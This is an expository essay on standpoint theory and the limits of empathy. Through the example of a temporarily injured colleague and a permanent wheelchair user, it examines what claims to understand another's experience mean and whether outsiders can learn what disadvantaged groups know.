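# Standpoint Theory and the Limits of Understanding Another's Experience

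## What it means to claim to understand someone else's experience

People often say "I know how you feel", and the person who hears it often disagrees. The remark is a claim of empathy, a claim to understand another person's experience. Several fields bear on whether such claims can be true. Standpoint theory, which took shape in feminist philosophy, holds that what people can easily know depends on their social position. Philosophers of mind ask whether anyone can know what an experience is like without having had it. Psychologists measure how well people read each other's thoughts and feelings. Some of the disagreement over claims of empathy arises because these writers do not all mean the same thing by "understand".

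An example shows the difficulty of claiming to understand someone else's experience. Tom has broken his ankle and is near the end of six weeks on crutches. He meets Joan, a colleague who has used a wheelchair for twenty years and will use one for the rest of her life, waiting beside a lift that has broken down for the third time that month. He tells her that he knows how she feels.

Tom's claim to understand Joan's experience may be true, depending on what he meant by it. On crutches, he learned to plan a route around stairs and found out how hard it is to carry a cup of coffee across a room. But he knew from the first day roughly when he would return the crutches to the hospital, and he felt them as a loss compared with walking. Joan may not compare her wheelchair with anything. She uses it to get to work, and this morning she is annoyed with the lift, not the chair.

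### What the speaker might mean

The word "empathy" is little help here. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the psychologist Daniel Batson counted eight phenomena that go by the name, including knowing what another person is thinking, copying their posture, and feeling distress at seeing them suffer. Five possible meanings matter for Tom.

He may mean that he knows facts about Joan's life, such as that the lift often fails or that she leaves home forty minutes early in case it does. He can learn all this by asking her, without ever having used crutches himself. Facts can also support conclusions about feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of someone who knows that a woman has been diagnosed with depression, knows what depression is, and infers that she feels sad. Some psychologists would call this "cognitive empathy", although most people expect empathy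 to involve some grasp of the feeling from the inside.

Or Tom may mean that he can tell what Joan is feeling at this moment. Psychologists call this skill empathic accuracy. *Empathy in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease* (Fernandez-Duque, Hodges and colleagues, 2009) defines it in the usual way, as the match between what a person reports having thought and felt and what someone else infers. *Specially Motivated, Feminine, or Just Female* (Hodges, Laurent and Lewis, 2010) describes the standard way to measure it, developed by the psychologist William Ickes. Researchers film a person talking about an event in her life. She then watches the film, stops it wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Other people watch the film and guess what was in her mind at each of those points. Trained coders, or sometimes the woman herself, score the guesses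 against her notes. One new mother, for instance, noted that she had been thinking she was tired all the time but that it was worth it. Fernandez-Duque's team gave viewers a list of words to accept or reject at that point; "tired" and "fulfilled" matched her note, and "overwhelmed" did not.

This procedure treats the person's own report as correct. If Joan sincerely reports that she was calm about the lift, but Tom could see that she was furious, his answer is marked wrong.

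A third possibility is that Tom feels something like what Joan feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes several states that look alike from outside. In emotional contagion, Tom catches Joan's bad mood without noticing where it came from. In empathy proper, he feels frustration, knows he is responding to hers, and feels it about the same thing, the broken lift. In personal distress, her trouble makes him feel bad on his own account, perhaps because it brings back his worst week on crutches. Experimenters have found that people told to imagine themselves in another's situation report more of this self-directed distress than people told to imagine how the other person feels. That is a reason to be wary of Tom's remark, which starts from his experience with his own ankle.

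When Tom tells Joan he understands her experience, he may only mean that he cares. Empathic concern is feeling for another person and caring how she fares, and Batson's definition includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. It does not require feeling what she feels. Tom can be sorry that Joan is stuck while feeling cheerful about his own morning, and merely recognizing that she needs help may be enough to make him concerned.

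The boldest reading is that Tom knows what it is like to be in Joan's position. What-it-is-like knowledge concerns how an experience feels to the person who has it, as opposed to facts about it. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, observes that every type of experience, from grieving to riding a bicycle, has its own such knowledge. Many people believe that only someone who has had an experience can know what it is like. Philosophers still dispute this condition, and often approach it through Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. Even if the condition is correct, whether Tom meets it depends on how the experience is described, because he has faced a flight of stairs that he could not climb but has never been a permanent wheelchair user.

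People also use "empathy" to mean perceived empathy, which is how well understood the other person, here Joan, feels. Tom can try to make Joan feel understood, but only she can report whether he has succeeded.

### Having one without the others

When Hodges and colleagues ask people to describe the most empathic person they know, they tend to describe someone who can tell what they are thinking, feels for them, and shows it. People usually speak of these three qualities as a single ability, but someone can easily have one without the others.

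A person can judge someone else's feelings accurately without caring about her. An insurance investigator who suspects a claimant of exaggerating her needs might predict her every reaction, wish her no good at all, and keep his guesses to himself. Some clinical evidence also supports this. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested nine patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia that changes social behaviour. Spouses often describe people with this disease as unable or unwilling to take others' feelings into account. Yet these patients judged the feelings of people in filmed interviews as accurately as ten healthy older adults did, provided that the feelings were plain and steady. They did worse when the speaker's feelings were mixed, but so did eight patients with early Alzheimer's disease, which tends to leave social skills intact. Finding no difference between groups this small is weak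 evidence that none exists. Still, the pattern suggests that reading feelings depends heavily on general thinking ability, which a person can have whether or not she cares. People can also become more accurate for reasons other than concern. Hodges and colleagues report an experiment in which both men and women did so when the researchers promised to pay them according to their scores.

Feeling what someone else feels is separate from working out what they feel. *Empathy* (Zaki, 2016) reviews evidence that sharing feelings appears earlier in childhood and changes less as people grow up.

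Concern without accuracy is probably familiar to most disabled people. If Tom thought Joan was grieving for her legs when she was just late for a meeting, he would care about her but misunderstand what she felt. Perceived empathy can occur without either concern or accuracy. Joan may feel understood when a receptionist offers a practised "that must be so frustrating", even if he isn't thinking about her at all.

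The reverse also happens, and it matters more for Tom. In *Empathy without Simulation*, Ratcliffe imagines someone who tells a newly bereaved person, "I know just how you feel; one of my parents died too". The two losses are very similar, yet the mourner may still feel that the speaker does not understand her at all. Ratcliffe suggests that the speaker may be treating her grief as one more instance of a general type, or projecting his own grief onto her. By contrast, clinicians whom Ratcliffe cites found that patients with very unusual experiences could be moved simply by an interviewer asking about those experiences in a way that acknowledged how different they were. Joan might feel better understood by a colleague who has never been injured but who asks her what the trouble is.

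Someone can also know what another person's experience is like without understanding that person in other ways. Suppose Peter has used a wheelchair for as long as Joan has. If anyone other than Joan knows what that is like, Peter does. But he may still misjudge her mood this morning, dislike her, and deliberately show it.

So Tom's six weeks cannot support every part of his claim. He might have gained some sense of how an obstacle feels without learning anything about what Joan is thinking. Experiments are needed to determine which of these abilities shared experience improves.

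### Knowledge and degrees of understanding

Tom's sentence grates partly because of its verb. Philosophers usually treat knowledge as all or nothing, so Tom either knows that the lift is broken or does not. Understanding comes in degrees, so his understanding of why it keeps breaking could be slight, fairly good, or as good as an engineer's. *Bridging the Divide* (Kind, 2021) uses this contrast to argue that it is possible to understand lives very different from one's own. Kind suggests that the claim sounds most callous and overstated when someone says they *know* what such a life is like. They might still understand it deeply, though not completely. On this view, Tom would have done better to say, truthfully, that he now understands a little of what Joan deals with.

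Lee argues in *Knowing What It's Like* that knowledge of what an experience is like can range from approximate to exact. Lee imagines a Ms. Scarlet, who has spent her life in a black and white room. One day her captors let her spend five minutes in another room with a hundred labelled chips in different shades of red, one of them scarlet. They let her back in every day, and each day they test whether she can pick out scarlet without the labels. At first she confuses it with vermilion and crimson, but after a hundred days she hardly ever does. On the usual account, she learned what it is like to see scarlet the first time she saw it, which leaves her progress unexplained. Lee's explanation is that her knowledge of what it is like was approximate at first and exact by the end.

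If Lee is right, Kind's choice of verb matters less, because a person can also know something roughly. But the argument is awkward for Tom, because Ms. Scarlet had seen the very colour in question and still knew it only approximately. So having had an experience, even the right one, does not guarantee knowing it well.

### Social position

Tom could make up only some of what he lacks by spending more time on crutches. Kind distinguishes gaps between people that arise from an event, such as an assault or the death of a child, from gaps that arise from social position, which is where a person stands in a society's divisions of power, such as class, race, gender or disability. Tom's ankle injury was an event. While it healed, everyone at work treated him as someone who would soon be back to normal, and nobody wondered whether to promote him. Joan deals with buildings designed without her in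 mind and employers who may have unspoken doubts, and she will still be dealing with them next year.

Kind quotes the poet Claudia Rankine on a harsher example, the daily strain of knowing that as a black person one can be killed simply for being black. A white listener could not acquire that strain from a single bad night, because much of it is the expectation that the danger will continue. Kind also reports an argument by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Jackie Leach Scully that people imagine by drawing on their own bodies, histories and social surroundings, so non-disabled people face particular limits when they try to imagine being disabled. Such limits could be severe and still leave some understanding possible.

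### Can, may, and whose word decides

Suppose Tom tells Joan that he understands her experience, and she answers, "No, you don't." She could mean that he is unable to understand it, that he has no right to say he does, or that her account should be accepted over his if they disagree about her life. People often confuse these claims and treat an argument for one as proof of another.

The philosopher Laurence Thomas has written that a man could hardly do anything more insensitive to a woman who has been raped than suppose that he can imagine her pain. Kind points out that an argument from insensitivity, even a wholly successful one, shows only that people should not attempt or announce such a feat of imagination, not that they would fail at it. A nurse with thirty years on a spinal ward may understand a good deal about Joan and still put her off by saying so in the first minute. Ratcliffe notes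 that even an accurate account, if it comes too quickly, can leave a person feeling that nobody has engaged with her. Conversely, Tom, who understands rather little, may do no wrong if Joan takes his words as the stock phrase of a friendly colleague.

Whether someone understands another person's experience is a separate question from whose account of it should settle a disagreement. Imagine that Tom and Joan's employer can afford either a new lift or a ramp at the front door, and that they disagree about which obstacle causes Joan more difficulty. Thomas's answer to such disputes is moral deference, which means giving another person's account of her experience authority over one's own view of it. Tom could defer to Joan even if he thought he understood her situation well, because she will live with the mistake if he is wrong. A lack of understanding does not always lead to deference, since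 judges have to rule on the lives of people unlike themselves and cannot defer to both sides. People can also miss aspects of their own experience, and Ratcliffe describes therapists who notice what a client has not. Psychologists who measure empathic accuracy treat the account of the person who had the experience as correct for the purposes of their research.

If Tom confuses the questions and concludes from Joan's rebuke that he can never understand anything about her life, he loses one good reason to ask her about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that overemphasizing the impossibility of understanding may weaken political solidarity across lines of class, gender and race.

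The developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face the question of whose word decides on a much larger scale. A model picks up values in roughly three ways. First, its developer trains it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so its answers come to follow attitudes common among the people who wrote that text. Second, the developer writes rules for how the model should behave and uses them to produce or grade further training examples. Third, the developer pays or asks annotators to compare answers and mark the better one, then adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind they preferred. An annotator who has never used a wheelchair may have to choose between two answers about living with one, and unless the developer arranges otherwise, her choice counts for as much as Joan's would.

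## What standpoint theory says about social position and knowledge

Standpoint theorists claim that people with less power often find it easier to understand how power works, because they encounter it every day. They think the difference between Joan and Tom is typical. Joan, who uses a wheelchair, has known for years which doors in her building are too heavy to push and how long the landlord takes to send an engineer. Tom learned a little of this while on crutches and will forget most of it. Most standpoint theorists have been feminists writing about women, but the idea began as a claim about factory workers, and it could apply to anyone whom a society puts at a disadvantage.

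### Four claims

People use "standpoint theory" as a name for at least four claims, and it is possible to accept some and reject others.

According to the situated knowledge thesis, people's knowledge is partial and shaped by their social position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* illustrates this with an example from Terri Elliot, in which a person who walks up to a building sees the entrance, while a person in a wheelchair sees a great stack of stairs and no ramp. The thesis does not cover everything people know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that feminist philosophers do not suppose that gender affects whether someone knows that grass is green.

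The bolder inversion thesis holds that disadvantaged people tend to be better placed to know how their disadvantage works. Its name refers to a reversal of the usual ranking of who is knowledgeable. Wylie (2003) observes in *Why Standpoint Matters* that the poor and powerless are likely to be seen as uninformed or unreliable, yet may know things that privileged people do not know or would rather not know.

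According to the achievement thesis, people must work to gain a standpoint, which in the strict sense is a critical understanding of how power shapes a social position. Being poor, female or disabled is not enough to give someone a standpoint.

Finally, standpoint theorists argue that some inquiry, especially into power, should start from disadvantaged people's lives. The philosopher Sandra Harding did much to develop this rule about method. A researcher who follows it might ask why so many women do badly paid caring work, or why it seems normal for a woman to work one shift at her job and another at home.

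The inversion thesis depends on the situated knowledge thesis, since disadvantage could hardly help anyone know more if social position made no difference to knowledge. But the situated knowledge thesis does not by itself establish inversion. Position might shape what people know and still leave the powerful better informed, because they have had more schooling and more time to read. Anyone who believes the inversion thesis therefore has to explain how disadvantage helps. The achievement thesis limits the inversion thesis by allowing that many people whose disadvantage could help them know more never use that advantage.

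The rule about starting points is the least demanding. A sociologist who thinks most cleaners misunderstand why their wages are low could still begin a study of low pay with a cleaner's working day, because that day includes facts missing from the managers' records. She would draw her questions from the cleaners' lives and check the answers by the usual methods.

Theorists differ over which of these claims are central. Tanesini, in *Standpoint Then and Now*, regards the inversion thesis as the distinctive one, since other feminist philosophers, including postmodernists, also accept that knowledge is situated. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, lists the achievement thesis among the core claims but omits the rule about starting points, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the main three. Toole also complains that writers switch between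 saying that a disadvantaged position brings advantages and saying that a standpoint does. She thinks the situated knowledge thesis supports the first claim and the achievement thesis supports the second.

### Where the idea came from

In his account of the struggle between master and slave, Hegel argued that the slave could reach a freer understanding of himself by resisting the master and working on the world with his hands. Marx, Engels and later György Lukács applied this idea to factory workers. They argued that workers have an interest in finding out whom capitalism serves, and that they know its central relationships at first hand because they do the labour on which it runs. Marxists also believed that workers would one day become the whole of society and therefore already saw it in terms of everyone's interests. The first two reasons do not depend on that prediction.

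In *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983, reprinted 2020), Nancy Hartsock extended the argument from the factory to the home. Women did most of the work of bearing, feeding and raising the next generation. Society depended on this work but was not arranged to serve the women who did it. Someone who looks after a whole household is well placed to see whose needs go unmet. Hartsock quoted a novel in which a woman called Mira washes a toilet that three males use, and the floor and walls around it, and thinks this is why women are saner than men.

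Hartsock also used a psychoanalytic theory about how girls and boys separate from their mothers, which seemed to imply that women have their own style of thinking. Harding objected in 1986 that the supposedly feminine traits closely matched those that advocates of a pan-African world view claimed for African men as well as women. The objection is serious because traits that men elsewhere share can hardly come from growing up female. Hartsock's later work largely drops the psychoanalysis.

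The sociologist Dorothy Smith had been developing a related argument since the 1970s, starting from her own profession. A woman who became a sociologist learned to describe society in concepts that men had built from men's lives, then went home to cooking and children, which those concepts barely described. Smith described her as having a split consciousness. Smith added a practical proposal that sociologists begin their research from that everyday world and ask what their discipline had failed to describe.

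Black writers had already developed a similar idea in a different way. Toole traces it to W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote about double consciousness in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903), eighty years before Hartsock's essay. As Toole explains the argument that later writers took from Du Bois, members of an oppressed group have to see the world both from their own position and as the people with power over them see it, while the powerful do not have to learn how the oppressed see it. This argument would hold even if Marx had been wrong about labour, since it depends only on the oppressed having more to lose from misunderstanding the powerful than the powerful have from misunderstanding them.

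*Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) locates the double view in domestic work. In 1940 almost 60 per cent of employed Black women in the United States were domestic servants. They cooked for white families, raised their children and heard their secrets, but knew that they would never belong. Collins called this being an "outsider within", and she saw Black women in her own discipline, sociology, in a similar position. Of the 145 Black sociologists who received doctorates between 1945 and 1972, 21 were women. Women who entered the field repeatedly found that its textbooks either left Black women out or described mothers they did not recognize. Black feminists also asked which women white feminists meant when they generalized about "women".

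Collins's question changed the theory. Other critics, including Elizabeth Spelman and bell hooks, argued that no experience is common to all women, because no woman can neatly separate the effects of gender on her life from those of race or class. Standpoint theorists accepted this and began to write about many standpoints.

In 1988 Donna Haraway attacked the ideal of a detached observer who sees everything from nowhere. She called it "the God trick", because every actual observer is somewhere. Harding (1991) distinguished a perspective, which people have simply by occupying a position, from a standpoint, which they have to struggle for. She also argued for "strong objectivity", meaning that researchers should examine their own starting assumptions as critically as they examine their data. Wylie (2003) made the theory more cautious. She held that researchers have to find out case by case,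 using the best methods available, whether a given position helps with a given question.

### How position could affect knowledge

Disadvantage might help people to know more in several ways, most simply by giving them evidence. Joan finds out whenever the lift breaks, while Tom, now that he uses the stairs again, could work in the same building for a year without noticing. Servants collect evidence because their employers forget they are there. Collins describes the research of Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months. One day, while Rollins ate lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as though she weren't there, so she took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes without their seeming to notice.

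People also need a reason to pay attention to what is in front of them. Joan has one, because a broken lift makes her late. The landlord has a reason to ignore the lift, because repairs cost money. Tanesini makes the same point about groups. People who benefit from an arrangement may be better off not looking into it, while people it harms need to understand it to change it.

Watching for something becomes a habit if someone has to do it often enough. The philosopher Quill Kukla calls such habits second natures, and people can acquire them through training or repeated experience. Toole thinks that someone who has met a pattern of sexism, for instance, will probably notice further cases that others miss. That is plausible, but the same habit might also lead her to see sexism in a remark that was only clumsy.

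Social position also affects which concepts people have. Toole's example is "colorism", the preference for lighter over darker skin. Someone with this concept can look at a shelf of magazines and notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on the covers more often than dark-skinned ones. Someone without it may just see several Black actresses and think that things are improving. The people who suffer from a pattern have the most reason to find a word for it, so they tend to have one first. They also know the concepts that everyone else uses, so they have more concepts to draw on.

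Disadvantaged people have to understand the powerful as well as themselves. Under colonial rule, the Māori of New Zealand had to learn English, while the colonizers could get by without learning Māori. Wylie illustrates this with Blanche, the heroine of a detective novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche is a Black woman doing temporary domestic work for a rich white family in North Carolina, one of whom has committed murder. She overhears conversations and empties the bins, and she has become very quick at judging her employers' characters because her living depends on it. When she is stuck, she consults Miz Minnie, who knows the town's white families through the Black people who work for them. Blanche solves the murder before the authorities do.

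Blanche illustrates the idea well but is poor evidence for it, because Neely decided who the murderer was. Rollins's notes are real, but they record what happened to one observer. Together these examples show how disadvantage could improve someone's knowledge, but not how often it does.

Disadvantage can also make people know less. The philosopher Uma Narayan, whom Wylie cites, points out that oppression often works by keeping people out of education. Workers in a factory on the Mexican border may know exactly how their supervisors get more work out of them, but have no way of learning why the company moved the plant there from West Virginia or might move it next to Indonesia. Toole quotes Lidal Dror's warning that oppressed people can absorb false beliefs about their own situation. Even the double view has drawbacks, since a woman who spends her days imitating the people in charge may suppress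 what she knows from elsewhere. So the inversion thesis is much more convincing about how a disadvantage works day to day than about its distant causes.

### Redesigning a city block

Toole asks the reader to imagine having a contract to redesign a city block so that disabled people can use it. The contract suggests that the designer is the expert. But is a designer who is not disabled as well placed as a disabled person to judge what the block needs?

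Toole starts with a puzzle about a restaurant bill. Two friends always add a 20 per cent tip and split the total in their heads, and over the years they have been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Philosophers call them epistemic peers because they have the same evidence and are equally good at handling it, so neither has an obvious reason to trust her own answer more. If one of them has drunk too much wine, or has guessed without looking at the bill, they are no longer peers. Toole says that a person has an epistemic advantage on a question when she is more likely to be right about it, which happens when she has more of the relevant evidence or is more competent with it.

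Suppose Joan lives on the block. She knows where delivery vans park across the dropped kerb, which crossing light turns red while she is halfway over, and which café keeps its step-free door locked. The designer could discover some of this in an afternoon, but only if she knew what to look for. Joan may also draw better conclusions from the same evidence. If she saw a plan with a ramp, she might notice immediately that the door at the top opens outwards and would push her back down.

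On these points Joan meets Toole's conditions, and it is as reasonable to call her an expert as it is to call a mechanic one. But the designer knows where the drains run, how steep a ramp the law allows and what builders charge. This is a problem for Toole's definition because it joins its conditions with "or". If Joan has more evidence about the block and the designer is better at reasoning about slopes, each has an advantage by the definition, but they cannot each be more likely than the other to be right about the same ramp. The definition works only if the two are equal on the other condition, or if the question is narrow enough that one kind of knowledge settles it. Joan can say where people get stuck, but deciding what to build takes both her knowledge and the designer's.

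It also needs more people than Joan. She may want every kerb lowered to road level, while a blind neighbour who uses a cane to find the edge of the pavement wants to be able to feel where it ends. Toole claims only that disabled people are better placed to judge what would help people like themselves, and a wheelchair user and a blind man may have little in common when it comes to kerbs.

### From perspective to standpoint

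All this gives Joan a perspective, the outlook she has simply by occupying her position. To reach a standpoint, she would have to understand why the block is as it is. The usual name for this process is consciousness-raising, in which people who share a social position meet, compare their experiences, look for common features, and ask what causes them. Feminist groups worked this way, and standpoint theory appeared in universities at about the same time.

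Joan might at first think of the lift as bad luck. At a meeting of disabled employees, she hears from a man who sat at his desk through a fire drill because nobody had planned how to get him out, and from a woman who missed a promotion because her manager assumed she could not travel. They start to see that in each case someone had planned for a standard employee who could walk. Joan then reads the drawings for the new office differently. She has learned little new about her own life, but she can now connect it with other people's lives and with decisions that somebody made and could change.

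Toole compares this with medical training. A doctor and a patient can read the same file listing anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face, and the patient thinks of panic attacks while the doctor suspects high blood pressure. Similarly, she argues, two people who both have the concept of sexual harassment can watch the same scene, and the one who has been through consciousness-raising may recognize harassment where the other sees harmless flirtation. Her example of a group with a standpoint is the Combahee River Collective, Black lesbian feminists who worked together from about 1974 to 1980. In their 1977 statement, they described what both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist movement had failed to see.

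The comparison is weak in one respect, because the doctor can measure the patient's blood pressure and find out whether she was right. A group that compares experiences may convince itself of a pattern that isn't there, and Toole gives no similar way to check. She holds that consciousness-raising is both necessary and sufficient for a privileged standpoint, which also means that outsiders can reach one. If only groups that come to see their situation correctly count as having raised their consciousness, her claim is true more or less by definition. If every group that goes through the process counts, some will surely be mistaken. Toole acknowledges that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint, and leaves the problem to others. Until someone solves that problem, it makes sense to check a group's conclusions and not to treat them as more credible just because the group went through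 consciousness-raising.

### Two misreadings

Critics have often taken standpoint theorists to mean that disadvantaged people automatically know better. Wylie doubts that anyone who defended standpoint theory as a theory of knowledge ever believed this. She reports that Hartsock and Smith were appalled when readers attributed to them the idea that women share a fixed nature. Tanesini thinks the psychoanalytic half of Hartsock's essay gave readers some excuse, because it seemed to describe a way of thinking that women have just by being women. Collins wrote that Black women share a standpoint, but that its outlines may not be clear to them.

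Still, a social position can sometimes help people notice what others miss, even if they have not achieved a standpoint. Wylie's evidence comes from archaeology, where women began to ask neglected questions about gender in the past. Nearly half the people at the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, disclaimed any connection with feminism. Many of the women in the new field belonged to the first generations of archaeologists in which women made up more than a fifth, and Wylie thinks that their presence in such a masculine profession was enough to make some of them notice what their colleagues took for granted. This is one discipline, and other things were changing at the time, but it suggests that the achievement thesis should not lead anyone to ignore people who have not achieved a standpoint.

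The inversion thesis ranks some views of society above others, so no one who accepts it can hold the other misreading of standpoint theory, that truth is relative to groups and one thing is true for women and another for men. The philosophers Helen Longino and Susan Hekman raised a better objection, asking who can judge that the view from below is clearer if everyone sees from a particular social position.

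Wylie answers by separating two meanings of "objective". A researcher is objective if she has no stake in the result, while a claim is objective if it fits the evidence, is consistent, agrees with what is already well established and explains what it should. A researcher with a stake can still produce objective claims, and sometimes her stake helps. Tanesini gives the example of feminist primatologists who paid attention to female apes and so learned more about how primates organize their societies. They looked there because of their politics, but a colleague with no interest in feminism could watch the same apes and check their findings. On Wylie's version, then, people can test whether a disadvantaged position helped by comparing the results, without needing a view from nowhere.

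Tanesini prefers an older and more openly political version. She reads the early theory, especially Hartsock's, as a descendant of Marxism, in which a standpoint is a body of ideas that helps a group understand its situation and improve it. People adopt its concepts partly because they explain things and partly because they are useful for winning freedom. In her example, some feminist social scientists stopped defining divorce as the break-up of a family and defined it as two adults ceasing to be spouses while remaining parents. They could then ask whether a family in two households was sometimes better for its more vulnerable members, which is hard to ask if divorce by definition ends the family.

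Tanesini concludes that truth and political usefulness are too entangled here for anyone to assess such a theory on completely impartial grounds. This makes the charge of relativism harder to answer. She does not think each group has its own truth, because she believes some values are better than others and people can defend them with reasons. But unlike Wylie, she cannot simply point to neutral evidence, and she grants that her answer is less likely to persuade non-feminist opponents.

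Her example may not require her to give up so much. Researchers chose the new definition for political reasons, and it let them ask a question they would otherwise have missed. But once they have asked whether a child is doing well in two households, a researcher who disapproves of divorce can count the same school absences and nights of broken sleep. They may disagree about whether to call the result a family, and about how much the parents' happiness should weigh against the child's, but these disagreements don't change the counts.

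## Whether people outside a group can learn what its members know

Suppose a committee redesigning an office asks Tom what disabled staff need, and he replies that he couldn't possibly know because he can walk. He is making a strong claim about knowledge, even though he sounds modest. Standpoint theorists agree that Tom's disabled colleague Joan starts with a better understanding of such questions, but they disagree about whether he can learn what she knows.

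Philosophers sometimes talk about themselves as Tom does. Kate Manne's *Down Girl* (2018) is about how misogyny keeps all women in their place, but it concentrates on women who are straight, white and not transgender. Manne said that her privileged position let her see only a small part of the subject, and that she would inevitably make a mess of it if she tried to cover more.

Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, uses Manne's remark to illustrate what she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. According to this thesis, privileged people face inescapable and important limits on what they can know about other people's oppression.

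### The argument for a permanent limit

Few standpoint theorists explicitly defend the thesis that privileged people can never understand some important things about oppression, but Tilton argues that it follows from two claims many of them make. The first is that only people in a disadvantaged position can achieve the standpoint that goes with it, so that only women, for example, can achieve a feminist standpoint. The second is that anyone without that standpoint will fail to understand important things about the corresponding form of oppression.

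Sharon Crasnow is the clearest source for the claim that only members can achieve a standpoint. In a 2008 article she said three times that a disadvantaged position is necessary, though not sufficient, for the knowledge a standpoint brings. Patricia Hill Collins wrote that Black women's shared experiences give them an "angle of vision" unavailable to others, and in 1986 she concluded that only Black women could produce Black feminist thought. She later rejected that conclusion as separatist. Tilton cannot see what justified the change, since Collins kept the premises that had led to her original conclusion.

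Hartsock wrote that from some perspectives people cannot see how society really works, however well they mean. This is weak support for the claim that outsiders cannot learn what a group's members know, because a person might be able to change perspective. But Hartsock also wrote that people's material lives limit what they understand, which sounds more permanent.

Calling disadvantage necessary but not sufficient for knowledge appealed to theorists because they could deny that it brings knowledge automatically and still give it a special role.

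The claim that people without a standpoint miss important things has wider support. Hartsock, Collins and Wylie thought that such people have a distorted picture of society, and Sandra Harding wrote that "maximally critical assessments" are possible only from marginalized standpoints. But Harding denies that only members can achieve a standpoint, so her view doesn't imply that outsiders can't learn what members know. Her rule is that research should start from women's lives, and a man can follow it as well as a woman can. Maureen Linker, whom Toole quotes, agrees that a person can earn this knowledge without belonging to the group. She adds that some members lack it because they don't know the group's history or don't identify with the group.

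Harding sometimes wrote as though a man had to learn to see as a woman does. She described feminist research as starting from "the perspective of women's lives" and called one chapter "Reinventing Ourselves as Other". The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus proposed giving up the word "standpoint" because she thought it would always mislead people in this way, since it is a metaphor about where someone stands to look. Tilton keeps the word but distinguishes it from "perspective". On her account, a man who achieves a feminist standpoint understands how sexism works without acquiring a woman's perspective. There is no single such perspective for him to acquire, because women differ.

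### What Brownmiller missed

Tilton's best evidence against the thesis comes from two books by white feminists. Susan Brownmiller's *Against Our Will* (1975) argued that rape is a means of controlling women rather than a series of random crimes. The book was groundbreaking, but Angela Davis pointed out that it relied on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. The myth also harms Black women, because it is part of a wider belief that Black people have uncontrollable sexual urges, and people who hold that belief are less likely to believe a Black woman who reports a rape.

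Being white may help to explain Brownmiller's mistake, but it did not make the mistake unavoidable. Three years earlier Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had called the myth of the Black rapist the "twin" of the myth of the bad Black woman, and had written that both served to excuse the exploitation of Black people.

Lerner is a counterexample to the claim that no white person could understand this connection, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. Her example does not show that she understood everything Davis did, but a defender of the thesis who insists that she missed something would have to say what it was and why it mattered. Lerner also credited Black women with seeing the connection very clearly and being among the first to fight lynching. Her remark comes from a documentary history of Black women that she edited, so she had presumably read a great deal of what they wrote.

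Tilton thinks Lerner and Davis started from unequal positions. A woman pushed into a demeaning role is more likely to notice the pushing than a man pushed into a flattering one. She also knows herself and her friends, so she can tell that the stereotypes about them are false, and she has a reason to ask who benefits from those stereotypes. A privileged man's experience lacks this evidence and may mislead him, because people who depend on him have reasons to hide what they think. The philosopher Charles Mills quotes a Black American folk poem whose speaker has one mind for white people to see and another that he knows is really his. An employer who relies on his memories of a cheerful servant could be confident but wrong about what the servant thought.

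Privileged people have to start from other people's experiences by reading what they have written, talking with them and questioning stereotypes about them. Mariana Ortega warns that some white feminists read and cite women of colour, sincerely wish them well and still misunderstand them, a condition she calls "loving, knowing ignorance". Her remedy, taken from María Lugones, is to enter other people's worlds by learning their languages and joining in what they do.

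Few people have time for that. Tilton replies that most don't need to, because Lugones wanted to understand what it is to be another person, whereas a standpoint is an understanding of how an injustice works. She thinks standpoints come in degrees, so a man who has done some of the work will usually understand sexism better than one who has done none. This is reasonable, but Ortega's warning still applies to him. If his ignorance feels like knowledge, he is badly placed to judge how much he understands. Talking to women at least gives them a chance to correct him, although Tilton accepts that he will almost certainly hurt some of them.

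### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

Someone could also avoid the thesis by agreeing that only members can achieve a standpoint but denying that other people miss anything very important. Tilton finds a view like this in the work of Quill Kukla, who holds that some knowledge comes only from living in a certain kind of body or place and can't be acquired just by listening to someone else. Kukla's examples include how disabled people know where a building will cause trouble, how readily women, people of colour and transgender people notice bigotry against them, and how easily city dwellers dart through crowds.

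Tilton accepts that such knowledge exists but denies that it amounts to a standpoint, because people acquire it with little effort. She also objects that Kukla's account makes disadvantage nothing special, since mechanics know about cars and French people know about France in much the same way. Privileged people can make the same kind of claim. The journalist Jesse Singal reports that Elon Musk said people without children lack a stake in the future, then told the philosopher Amanda Askell that she could not understand his point until she had a child. If living through something is what counts, a billionaire father has private knowledge just as Joan does.

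Kukla's examples differ in whether Tom can learn these things, which matters to him whether or not the word "standpoint" fits. Joan can tell him that the door on the third floor is too heavy to open from a wheelchair, and then he will know it too. She cannot pass on her skill at judging unfamiliar doors just by describing it. But an architect who spent years watching wheelchair users try her doors might acquire much of this skill without using a wheelchair herself. A white employee may never witness bigotry that people conceal from outsiders, but he can believe a colleague who has.

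Tilton also considers the response that anyone can reach the same critical understanding, but that it counts as a standpoint only when a member of the group reaches it. She rejects this because calling it a standpoint would no longer mark any difference in what people know. A group might still have political reasons to want its own name for an analysis its members produced, but those reasons don't affect whether outsiders can learn it.

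### Advantages that come from circumstances

In 2023, the philosopher Lidal Dror distinguished two versions of the inversion thesis, which *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* (Larson, 2026) quotes. On the weak version, disadvantaged people tend to be better placed to know how their disadvantage works because of what usually comes with their social position, such as more evidence and a stronger motive to look for it. Anyone else who obtained the evidence and the motive could know as much. On the strong version, the advantage comes from the position itself, so nobody outside it could know as much.

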